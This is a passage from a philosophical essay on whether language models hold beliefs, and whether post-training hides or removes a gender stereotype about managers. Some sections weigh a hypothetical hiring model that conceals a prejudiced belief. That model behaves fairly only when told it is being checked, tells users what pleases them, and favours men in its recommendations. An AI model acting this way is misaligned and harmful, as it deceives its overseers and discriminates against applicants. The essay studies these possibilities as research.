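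These conditions mostly concern what a model affirms and denies rather than what it does, whereas Schwitzgebel's account for people gives no such priority to speech. But he says further conditions could be added, and for a model that ranks applicants or allocates work, its decisions would be a natural addition. With decisions included, a model that always denied the stereotype but almost always decided as if it were true would rightly count as a hard case.

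The stability condition could mean that models have no beliefs at all. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. He concluded that such models were too erratic to have beliefs* on many subjects, though not on the capital of France.

More recent models answer more consistently. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95%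 of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing, but were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is good evidence that strong models can be consistent enough to have beliefs*. It doesn't show that they are consistent about women and management, because none of the cases was about stereotypes. Developers have deliberately trained models to give certain answers about stereotypes, and the models' other dispositions may not have changed to match.

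### What suppression should do

In people, the dispositions that make up a belief usually go together, which is what makes it useful to talk about beliefs at all. We have reason to expect them to diverge in a language model, because post-training rewards particular responses, such as rejecting a sexist statement. It would be surprising if this changed the model's advice, rankings and inferences by the same amount. This expectation depends partly on what we know about post-training, since dispositionalism is an account of what belief is and can't by itself predict the result of an experiment.

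If a model has only some of the dispositions that make up belief in a stereotype, a simple yes or no can't accurately answer whether it believes the stereotype. Suppose a model always rejects the statement that women are worse managers and ranks applications fairly, but gives women more discouraging advice about promotion. Someone using it to summarise research on leadership could reasonably say that it doesn't believe the statement, while a woman using it as a career coach could reasonably say that it does, or at least that it treats her as if it did. The most accurate description would list the situations in which the model acts as if it believes the statement and say how strongly it does so in each.

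For a dispositionalist, a persisting attitude is the part of the profile that survives training. On this view, once we know everything the model is disposed to do, there is no further question about what it really believes. So a few biased choices don't amount to an attitude either. *Beliefs and Biases* asks whether implicit biases are more like cholesterol levels, which stay fairly steady, or heart rates, which change from minute to minute. If a model's preference for Ben disappears when someone rewords the question or changes the names, it is closer to a heart rate, and there may be no lasting pattern to call an attitude.

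A reminder could help show what kind of split it is. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ellen, says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a man. If someone pointed this out, she would withdraw the rule. A model resembles Ellen if it stops favouring Ben once a user reminds it that sex is no guide to managing ability. If it agrees with the reminder and still favours Ben, it resembles Juliet, and the case for saying that it partly believes the stereotype is stronger.

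The prediction raises a problem for the view, however. Schwitzgebel concedes that if split profiles were the norm, there would be little point in having profiles of beliefs. Split profiles may well be the norm for models on subjects with heavy post-training. In that case, calling a model "in between" would be true but not very informative, and it would be better to report the dispositions themselves.

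### Does the mechanism matter?

Critics complain that dispositionalism doesn't explain anything. Saying that a model favours Ben because the model partly matches the profile of a sexist doesn't identify which process inside it produced the choice, or explain why training failed to remove that process. Some philosophers conclude that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying processes.

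Schwitzgebel answers that explaining how a belief works is different from saying what it is. Personality psychologists, for example, can study extraversion without defining it by a pattern of brain activity. In the blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he imagines aliens who act and feel just as we do but have very different internal structures. It would be odd to deny that they believe what they seem to believe. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he also argues that representationalism relies on too simple a picture of how minds are built.

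*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives a different reason for not relying on internal measurements alone. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. Acceptance can change with the practical stakes, whereas belief should stay the same until the evidence changes. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish acceptance from belief. To find out which one a model has, we would need to vary the stakes and the evidence and see how its behaviour changes.

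These replies succeed against the demand that belief be defined by mechanism, but mechanism still matters. The dispositions that make up a belief include what a model would do in situations nobody has tested. A new kind of task might bring out the association between men and management if training only covered it up, but shouldn't if training erased it. Evidence from inside the model can help us predict which will happen, so a dispositionalist has good reason to want it. But a dispositionalist must deny that an internal difference could matter to belief if it never affected anything the model would do, think or feel.

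### Is a refusal an excuse?

A model's refusal to say that women are worse managers might be like Joe's silence about his beer. If post-training works as an excusing condition, the refusal doesn't count against the model having the belief. But if post-training has changed the model's dispositions, the refusal is one sign among others that the model doesn't have the belief, or holds it less fully than before.

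Post-training can be an excuse even though it changes the model's own weights. An excuse can come from outside, as when a gunman orders Joe to keep quiet, but Joe's stinginess is part of Joe and still excuses him. How far the change spreads matters more than whether it is internal. If a model refuses only when a question openly mentions women, and its advice, rankings and inferences are the same as before training, the training looks like an excuse for the refusal. If those have shifted too, the model's profile has changed.

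A flat denial is harder to excuse than a refusal. Joe can deny having beer and still believe that he has some, because he intends to mislead his guest. To excuse a model's denial, we would need evidence of something that functions like that intention, and a biased ranking doesn't provide it. Agreement with a prejudiced claim under a hostile system prompt doesn't provide it either, since the model may only be playing a role.

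Schwitzgebel also insists that excuses must have limits, since otherwise one could defend any claim about what someone believes. This applies to both sides of the argument about models. If we dismiss every egalitarian answer as the product of training, nothing a model says could count against its being sexist. Likewise, we could not use anything it does as evidence against its being egalitarian if we dismissed every biased decision as a mere association.

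## Interpretivism, and the case that models believe nothing

Interpretivists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. It follows that we may treat a model's denial of a stereotype as hiding a belief in it only if doing so makes better sense of everything the model does than taking the denial at face value.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

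The view's best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett described a way of predicting behavior that he called the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer can predict that it will rescue its queen without knowing anything about its circuits. If this method reliably predicts the computer's moves, Dennett would say that the computer believes its queen is in danger, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it does.

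Davidson asked how anyone could learn to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. A sentence spoken in the rain might mean "it's raining", or it might mean "it's sunny" and the speaker is mistaken. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, and can only get started by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

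Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that interpretivists must attribute beliefs and desires together. Taking an umbrella suggests that a woman believes it will rain only if we assume she wants to stay dry. Decision theory has an exact version of this idea. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that, by Savage's theorem, an agent with coherent enough preferences must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. One can then call those probabilities the agent's beliefs.

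Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an interpretation by how accurately it predicts, how wide a range of situations it covers and how easily its predictions can be worked out. The idea that apples fall because they want to reach the ground is easy to use but predicts nothing, since we can tell when an apple wants this only by watching it fall. The idea that a friend wants coffee predicts that she will go to a café, that she won't want a fifth cup and that she may well want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would give more accurate predictions about her, but nobody could do the calculation. An interpretation can still be good if it fails in some cases. When people shiver or misspeak, we explain it by their biology and don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

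### Invented names, ordinary talk and quasi-beliefs

By these criteria, Lederman and Mahowald think there is a fair case that language models have beliefs. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We could in principle explain this from the model's weights, but it is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. If the model then makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict in the same way that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

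Lederman and Mahowald's more original argument is about names. Someone who thinks of a language model as a library or photocopier can say that its words have meaning because people's words did. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because its author was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this could explain even most of the new sentences a model writes. But they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. If no earlier text used that name for him, GPT-4 can't have copied the connection.

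On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone because whoever introduced it intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald find no person who could have supplied that intention. The user didn't know whom GPT-4 would pick, and the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a machine had produced the prompt at random. Readers can interpret the words, but they could also interpret letters the wind had blown into the sand. So either GPT-4 had the intention, or we need a different theory of names, or "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody.

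The paper claims only that this is some evidence for beliefs and intentions, and the Robespierre case is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 never wrote down its choice, so it may have settled on Robespierre only as the details accumulated. In the paper's other case, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names the parts and then describes the picture using those names. This case avoids the problem because the things the model names are on the page.

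Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the ordinary observation that people ask ChatGPT questions and see it answer them. Cappelen and Dever argue that we mean this literally, not as loose talk or pretence. As Millière and Buckner summarise the next step, answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that ChatGPT answers also justifies us in ascribing those beliefs and intentions to it. Even if this argument works, it doesn't settle whether a model believes the prejudiced things it says. An insincere answer is still an answer, so GPT-4 could have any number of beliefs without believing what it says about women managers.

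In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to use interpretation without first deciding whether interpretivism is true. He stipulates that a system has a quasi-belief if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he calls this approach quasi-interpretivism. An interpretivist would call the same thing a belief. Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, so "quasi" doesn't mean "weak" or "fake". He assigns them to the conversation rather than to the model as a whole, which matters for who the believer is. Using his definition, a researcher can ask whether GPT-4 quasi-believes that women are bad managers and compare interpretations of its behaviour.

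### One record, three interpretations

Suppose a model helps a company hire people. Researchers ask it 20 times, in different words, whether women make worse managers, and it answers no every time. They then give it 100 pairs of applicants for management jobs, each a man and a woman with equally good records. It recommends the man 70 times. In 100 similar pairs for technical jobs, it recommends the man 50 times. The researchers have varied the names and the order of the applicants, so neither explains the gap.

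The model may believe the stereotype and hide it. That fits its denials and explains why the gap appears only for management jobs. But we then have to assume that the model wants to hide the belief, and explain why it hides it in what it says but not in whom it recommends.

Perhaps the model instead disbelieves the stereotype and makes mistakes. That fits its denials too, and the even split for technical jobs. But random mistakes would favour women as often as men, so this interpretation must also assume that the model tends to favour men for management jobs.

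Alternatively, the model may have no view about women and deny the stereotype because its developers trained it to. Some leaning would still be needed to explain its choices between equal applicants, perhaps an association between words that falls short of a view. Random choice is an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin comes up heads 70 or more times in 100 tosses only about once in 25,000 attempts.

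The leaning is clearly worth adding because it greatly improves the fit with only one extra number. A 70% chance of recommending the man makes the observed result about 3,700 times as probable as a 50% chance does. All three interpretations can include that number, though, so the experiment shows that the model favours men for management jobs but provides almost no evidence of why.

Concealment is the most complicated of the three, because it needs a belief, a wish to hide it and a policy about where to hide it. To justify these extra parts, it has to predict something that the other two don't. Suppose the researchers repeat the management task with a reminder that sex is no guide to managing ability. In half the trials they add that someone will check the recommendations for bias, and in the other half that nobody will. In a separate set of trials, with no checking, they replace the reminder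 with an unsupported claim that women manage better.

| Interpretation | Reminder, with checking | Reminder, no checking | Bare claim that women manage better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it and hides it | Gap closes | Gap remains | Still favours men |
| Disbelieves it but slips | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks about as much | Roughly even |
| Has no view | Follows the wording | Follows the wording | Favours women |

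Real results would be messier, because a wary concealer might doubt that nobody was checking and so behave well in both sets of trials. But if someone explained away every failed prediction like this, their theory would no longer predict anything, and an interpretivist would count that against it.

### How charity bears on prejudice

Davidson's principle of charity counts against ascribing prejudice. If we say that the hiring model believes women are worse managers, we ascribe to it a false and badly supported belief, when it could have learned better from its training text. If we add that it is hiding this belief, we also have to treat its 20 true statements as lies. Other things being equal, Davidson's interpreter should prefer to say that the model believes what it says and sometimes fails to act on it.

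But the purpose of charity is to make sense of the speaker, so it allows us to ascribe a mistake when we can see how someone would have come to make it. A model trained on many sexist sentences has an obvious source for a sexist mistake. Charity also favors interpretations that make the speaker consistent, and here that supports ascribing the prejudice. A model that believed the stereotype and hid it would have reasons for both its denials and its recommendations, whereas a model that merely slips is inconsistent. So charity sets a presumption against ascribing prejudice, but a persistent pattern that is hard to explain as slips can overturn it.

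Interpreters might also reasonably disagree. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, cites research showing that people follow many different norms when they ascribe beliefs. He argues that interpretivists should therefore accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. The hiring model's developer wants to know what the model will say to customers, and might describe it as an egalitarian with a flaw. A woman the model has turned down has more use for an interpretation that predicts its recommendations. If Curry is right, there may be no further fact about which of them is right about what the model believes, although they can still agree about the 70%.

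### When suppression would be a sign of a persisting attitude

Suppose that a base model readily agreed that women are worse managers, and that after post-training the same model denies it. Does the denial show that the belief is still there underneath? We can compare the hypothesis that the model still believes the stereotype and hides it with the hypothesis that it now disbelieves it:

new odds = old odds × P(denials | hides) / P(denials | disbelieves) × P(other behaviour | hides) / P(other behaviour | disbelieves)

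A competent concealer would deny the stereotype, and so would a sincere egalitarian, so the likelihood ratio for the denials is about 1 and they don't shift the odds, however many we collect. On interpretivism, then, suppression is a sign of a persisting attitude only if ascribing concealment predicts the model's other behaviour better than the alternatives do. This treats the denials and the other behaviour as separate pieces of evidence. The base model's earlier agreement with the stereotype could raise the prior odds of concealment, but not by much, because a base model readily continues text of any kind.

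Interpretivists ascribe beliefs and desires together, so anyone who says a model is concealing a belief also has to say what the model wants. In discussing why models answer so inconsistently, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. This would explain both the denials and GPT-4's agreement with stereotypes under a hostile system prompt. But it would explain them equally well if the model had no view about women at all, because a model could try to please users without having opinions of its own. To find out what such a model believes, we have to look at choices where no answer would please anyone more than another.

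Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers from one number for its degree of belief. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions, but developers had little reason to train in particular answers on the subjects Smolin and Wilder chose. Predicting the behavior of a model that says one thing about women and does another should take two numbers, one for what it says and one for what it chooses. Researchers could test this by asking one model about many groups and many jobs. If the second number didn't improve the predictions, there would be little reason to doubt the model's denials. If it did, the model would be split between what it says and what it chooses, and we would still need something like the trials with and without checking to tell whether it was hiding anything.

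### "It only predicts words"

All of this assumes that models can have beliefs. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has given an influential reason to doubt it. He argues that when we ask a language model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. Knowing that "Neil Armstrong" is the likely continuation is not the same as knowing that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon. By the same reasoning, a model could learn that people often write "he" after "the manager" without believing anything about men or managers.

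The distinction is sound, and it is a good warning against inferring beliefs from single sentences. But it doesn't follow that a model has only the knowledge about words. Inferring that from its training objective commits the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever find the same mistake in remarks that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it would be wrong to conclude that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could argue instead that word prediction fully explains everything a model does, but would then have to show that it explains the things in dispute, such as answering questions, and couldn't assume that models never really do them.

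Goldstein and Levinstein add that learning about the world may be a good way to predict words. A model that had worked out some physics would do better at continuing a physics textbook. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that learning to predict words gives a model knowledge of more than words. The argument is less reassuring about stereotypes, because a model can improve its predictions both by learning what managers are like and by learning what people wrongly say about them.

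Shanahan also holds that a believer must be able to check its beliefs against the world, which a program that only continues text cannot do. This objection was stronger against the chatbots of a few years ago than it is against systems that process images, search the web and test programs by running them. But such contact with the world may not test a stereotype. For example, a hiring model that receives no data on how its recommended managers performed cannot detect that it was wrong about women.

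### Norms and meaning

Many philosophers think that belief is subject to a norm, usually that one should believe only what is true. On this view, a false belief is in some sense a mistake, in a way that a wrong guess in a quiz is not. Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that if there is any such norm, even a trivial one that comes with the concept of belief, then language models cannot have beliefs because of the way they are built. Those who deny that belief has norms can reject this argument. Those who accept a norm can ask which feature of a model's structure prevents it from applying. Training on prediction might seem to, since it rewards likely text even when that text is false. But Millière and Buckner describe an argument that post-training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts, because people reward answers partly for being accurate.

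The reply works less well for stereotypes than for capital cities. People rating a model's answer about women managers may reward it for being inoffensive, even if they haven't considered whether it is accurate. So if belief requires a history of selection for truth, a model might have beliefs about capital cities but only trained responses about women.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that models' outputs mean nothing because models lack the intentions that give words meaning. If someone says "a bat is stuck in the window", only the speaker's intentions settle whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that every word depends on intentions in this way, because any string of sounds could have meant something else. The intentions needn't be conscious, but models, they claim, don't have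 even implicit ones. On this view, GPT-4 doesn't reject a stereotype when it outputs "I disagree".

This argument assumes that models have no intentions, so its strength depends on their reasons for that premise. One reason is that a model gives "bat" the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the initial list. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates a word's numbers using the words around it, so the numbers for "bat" in a story about caves soon differ from those in a report on a cricket match. Another reason is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans and cannot detect that its data is language. But this describes the design before training, and Millière and Buckner point out that facts about untrained models often can't establish what trained ones can do.

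Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model might have implicit beliefs about which tokens go together. A stereotype would then be a belief about the word "woman", not about women. One could test this by borrowing Lederman and Mahowald's idea of a new name, telling the hiring model that the company calls its female applicants "Velans" and checking whether it recommends fewer Velans for management. If it does, it can't be relying on how often "Velan" appears near "manager", because the two words have never appeared together. It must have connected the new word with what it already associates with women. A determined sceptic could describe that as a more elaborate pattern among tokens, but that description would be much harder to use than "it favours men".

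Even if a model's outputs, such as the word "Ben", were meaningless, a company that followed its recommendations would still hire fewer women.

### Believers must be able to change their minds

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you are obliged to give it up given strong evidence against it, and that you can't be obliged to do what you are unable to do. On her view, a state that can't be revised in response to evidence is therefore not a belief. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it seems to have no beliefs by this standard.

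Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. A model given a few examples of a new task will usually do it better. They cite research in which GPT-2, an early language model, improved with each example roughly as an ideal statistical reasoner would. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. If this reply isn't enough, they suggest, the model may still have beliefs that are active during a conversation, even if nothing stored in its weights counts as a belief.

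On the evidence-based accounts, a prejudiced believer resists good counter-evidence. But under Helton's condition, if no evidence could ever change a model's stereotype, the model doesn't believe it, and calling the stereotype a defect may be more accurate. A prejudiced model must therefore be able to revise the stereotype but fail to do so, just as Solomon, the boy from the isolated farming community, could learn from the women at his university and doesn't. Such a model would readily revise other generalisations when a user showed it good studies, but would revise this one only under some conditions and usually keep it.

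### Answers that change with the question

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds. Shanahan and others have observed that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. If a model says one thing about women managers and the opposite five minutes later, no interpretation will predict its behaviour well, and an interpretivist has to conclude that it has no belief on the subject.

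Smolin and Wilder measured some of this instability by presenting the same decision in different ways. If a bet wins r points when something happens and loses one point when it doesn't, someone who only wants points should accept when the probability is above 1/(r + 1). For a bet that wins two points, that threshold is one in three. They compared such bets with instructions that stated the threshold directly, and with others that gave equivalent penalties for the two kinds of error. Weaker models acted on different thresholds depending on the wording, and often required more confidence before betting. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

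Some variation remained for another reason. The researchers had two models of different capability reason about a case several times, and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in each model's answers to the same case came from which reasoning it had already written. This makes it harder to say what "the model" believes, but less so if each conversation is a separate believer, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might be.

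People's beliefs aren't perfectly stable either. Jessica (2026), in the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a talk where an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker answered that people's beliefs also depend on how researchers ask about them. This shows that some inconsistency is compatible with belief, but not how much. Lederman and Mahowald sensibly answer that a system can have beliefs despite scattered contradictions, but not if it contradicts itself about everything. Chalmers likewise thinks that today's models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs but may lack them in some areas. Group stereotypes could easily be one of those areas, since post-training so strongly shapes what models say about them.

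### Does interpretivism ascribe too much?

If being interpretable is enough to have beliefs, too many things may count as having them. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. A standard example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that, on this view, ELIZA would also have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, even though it seems to differ from a modern model in kind, not degree.

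Lederman and Mahowald make a good case that the best interpretation of ELIZA ascribes no beliefs to it. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, a description of its stock responses would predict its behavior better than ascribing beliefs would, including when it would produce nonsense. Nobody has a comparably simple description of a large language model, and what researchers learn about its inner workings is usually too complicated to use for everyday prediction.

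But the same reply makes it harder to ascribe a particular prejudice. Even if we need beliefs to explain a model's behaviour in general, we may be able to describe one part of it very simply without them. "It recommends the man 70% of the time for management jobs" describes the hiring model's record as accurately as any statement about its beliefs, and is easier to use. To improve on that description, ascribing a belief would have to help us predict things that the percentage doesn't, such as discouraging advice to a woman who asks about promotion, or doubts about a department's prospects when a woman takes it over. If the model showed none of these, an interpretivist would have no reason to ascribe this belief to it, even if they ascribed thousands of others.

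## Representationalism: belief as an internal state with content

Representationalists think that for a model to believe women are worse managers, it must have an internal state with that content, and the state must function as a belief, which includes feeding into inferences and guiding action. On this view, two hiring models could each recommend the man over the woman for management jobs 70 times out of 100 while only one of them has the belief, because they could produce the same recommendations in different ways. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are well-known defenders of this view.

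### Information and use

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely when there is smoke. By the simplest definition, an internal state carries the information that p if P(p | state) > P(p). Dretske's stricter definition requires P(p | state) to be 1 under suitable background conditions.

An internal state can carry information without representing it, because the system might never use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have computed the board from them. The researchers therefore edited the activations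 to describe a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the board.

A hiring model will almost certainly carry the information that an applicant called Julia is a woman. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to alter the information inside the model and see whether Julia's ranking changes. Even if her ranking changed, they would have shown only that the model has a state that represents Julia as a woman. They would not yet have shown that it has one that represents women as worse managers.

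### How a state can be wrong

Beliefs can be false, but a state that simply stood for whatever reliably accompanied it, as smoke stands for fire, could never misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. This matters for prejudice because a state that couldn't misrepresent women couldn't be a false belief about them.

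One way to explain how an internal state can be wrong is to look at its history. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured it because it helped them catch flies. Its function is to track such objects, so it malfunctions if it responds when nothing is there. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's states functions in the same way, because training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. Unlike mutations, training adjustments aren't random, but in their view this difference doesn't matter, since both processes set a standard of success and failure.

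It is less clear what function training would give a stereotype. Perhaps the state survived training because it tracked what people write about women managers. Its content might then be "people describe women as worse managers", which is true of much text, and the model would not be mistaken about women.

How the model uses an internal state can help determine whether that state represents a stereotype as true or only represents what people say. The fact that people repeat a stereotype is no reason to rank anyone lower, so if the state lowers women's rankings even when their records are as good as men's, it is hard to describe it as representing only what people say.

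### Associations and beliefs in people

Philosophers have already had much of this debate about implicit bias in people. Most psychologists who study implicit bias treat it as association. Someone who associates the concepts BLACK and BAD tends to think of one when she thinks of the other, just as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. The belief that Black people are dangerous differs from this association because it has content that can be true or false, and she can draw conclusions from it.

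Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, proposes a way to tell whether an implicit bias is only an association. You can weaken an association between two things by presenting one without the other, or by pairing one with something of the opposite value, but not by arguing against it. If years of hearing a bell before dinner make you hungry whenever it rings, a good argument against being hungry won't stop the hunger. So if arguments or evidence change an implicit bias, it must be more than an association.

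Mandelbaum cites several experiments in which implicit attitudes seem to respond to reasoning. In one, people learned to dislike a stranger and then heard that the stranger disliked someone else. If their implicit attitudes were only associations, the two negative associations should have combined to make them dislike the third person. Instead, they came to like the third person, as if they had reasoned that their enemy's enemy was their friend.

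In another experiment, students read either strong or weak arguments for hiring Black professors. The strong arguments promised benefits such as 25% smaller classes, and the weak ones included the claim that the university would look trendy. Both texts mentioned African American professors equally often, but only the strong arguments reduced bias on the Implicit Association Test. Only the strong arguments had an effect in a parallel experiment on vegetables too, where one weak argument was that they look beautiful at weddings. A critic might suspect that hiring people to look trendy sounded insulting and so added a bad association of its own, but a similar explanation is less plausible for the vegetable experiment. Mandelbaum concludes that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs.

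Tamar Gendler thinks a state more primitive than belief explains many such cases, and she would call Juliet's reactions aliefs. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) defines an alief as a state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, and that is triggered by something in a person's surroundings or her own condition. For example, a woman might notice a Black stranger, feel afraid and tighten her grip on her bag. An alief produces behaviour directly, whereas a belief does so together with a desire. *Beliefs and Biases* quotes Gendler's test for distinguishing the two, which is that beliefs change with the evidence and aliefs change with habits.

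Neil Levy, who places implicit attitudes between associations and beliefs, cites evidence for both comparisons in *Am I a racist?*. People will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but they will pay less extra if it has since been washed. Washing has positive associations, so adding up associations would predict a higher price. Other results count against calling implicit attitudes beliefs. In one experiment, people preferred a drink sweetened from a jar labelled "sucrose" to one sweetened from a jar labelled "not poison", apparently because part of their thinking ignored the "not". In another, children heard other children say things about a Pokémon character that the listeners knew were false. The listeners rejected these opinions, but their implicit attitudes changed in response to them anyway.

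Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements", meaning they take part in some inferences and respond to some evidence, but not enough to be beliefs. A blog post on his view, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, adds that these attitudes don't affect behaviour in the systematic and predictable way that beliefs do.

Levy's view fits these experiments best because it explains both the successes and the failures of reasoning, but other explanations are still possible. Cermeño-Aínsa (2023), in *The Underlying Mechanisms of Implicit Bias*, reports that pairing, argument and mental imagery can all reduce implicit bias, and that combining them works better and for longer. He concludes that several mechanisms produce the bias. Byrd (2019), in *What We Can and Can't Infer about Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments*, likewise argues that if anything other than changing associations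 helps reduce implicit bias, both the standard associative view and its recent rival are false.

### The same test for a language model

Mandelbaum explains that the way someone learned something doesn't determine the structure of what they learned. Conditioning can lead a person to form complete thoughts, and she can pick up a mere association without any conditioning. So the fact that language models learn from which words occur together doesn't show that everything they learn is an association. We have to test what kind of state a model has.

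Researchers could adapt Mandelbaum's test to the hiring model by adding a short text before each pair of applications and measuring the gap between its recommendations of men and women. They would write a strong and a weak argument that women manage as well as men, using the key words equally often in each. A third text would just repeat that women are not worse managers. A fourth would require an inference, stating that everyone who passes a certain course manages equally well and that all the applicants have passed it, without mentioning women.

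| Added text | If the state is an association | If it is a patchy endorsement | If it is a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak argument | Both have the same effect | The strong one works better in some tasks | The strong one works better in most tasks |
| Repeated denial | Gap may grow | Gap may grow | Gap doesn't grow |
| Course that all applicants passed | No effect | Gap closes in some tasks | Gap closes in most tasks |

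These predictions assume that the model can follow the texts and that its bias is about how well women perform as managers, not how many managers are women.

Using a long list of successful women managers instead would be less informative. The list would weaken an association by pairing women with success, but it would also give a model with a prejudiced belief evidence against that belief, so the model should change in either case. A model might also favour women because it has worked out what the user wants. Comparing the strong argument with the weak one helps check for this, because both make the user's wishes equally plain.

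A harder problem is that an argument can change behaviour without changing the state behind it. A teacher who learns that she undermarks some students may add a few points to their essays while still finding those essays worse. A hiring model might likewise correct its recommendations after reading a good study but keep the original state, and its recommendations alone may not reveal this.

Aliefs are harder to look for in a model because they include a feeling. A model without feelings could have at most a similar state that links a representation directly to a response.

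### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Another reason to look inside models, according to Herrmann and Levinstein, is that the usual ways of rewarding honesty don't work on them. Suppose a researcher asks someone for the probability of a claim. She answers x, and the researcher pays her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If she thinks the probability is p, her expected payment is highest when x = p, so lying lowers it. A language model can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it. The offer also wouldn't undo post-training that rewarded the model for denying stereotypes.

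Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They judge a candidate state by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the state usually marks true sentences as true on settled subjects that the model should have learned about. Coherence means the marks are consistent with each other. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark. Early probes for truth did badly on coherence. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when researchers added negated sentences.

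Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model's internal marks of true and false works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the qualities of job applicants. Use means that the model relies on those marks when it writes. In an example Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. This change would be evidence that the model had been using that state.

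These standards are hard to apply to stereotypes. To check accuracy, researchers need claims that the model should get right, but a prejudiced belief would usually be false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest developing a method on true beliefs and then using it to find false ones. This depends heavily on uniformity. They think the evidence for uniformity so far is discouraging, but they expect better methods to help.

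A researcher might also mistake a state that tracks popular opinion for one that tracks truth. The two are hard to distinguish on easy factual questions, where most people usually believe the true answer. But popular stereotypes can be false, so a researcher might report that a model believes women are worse managers when it only represents that many people think so. Researchers could reduce this risk by including popular misconceptions in their tests, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. If a capable model's state represents these as true, it is probably tracking popularity.

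Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that current models represent the world, but they doubt that these representations guide behaviour consistently enough from one prompt to the next to count as beliefs. They still expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretivists to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings far more thoroughly than a person's.

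### From concepts to attitudes

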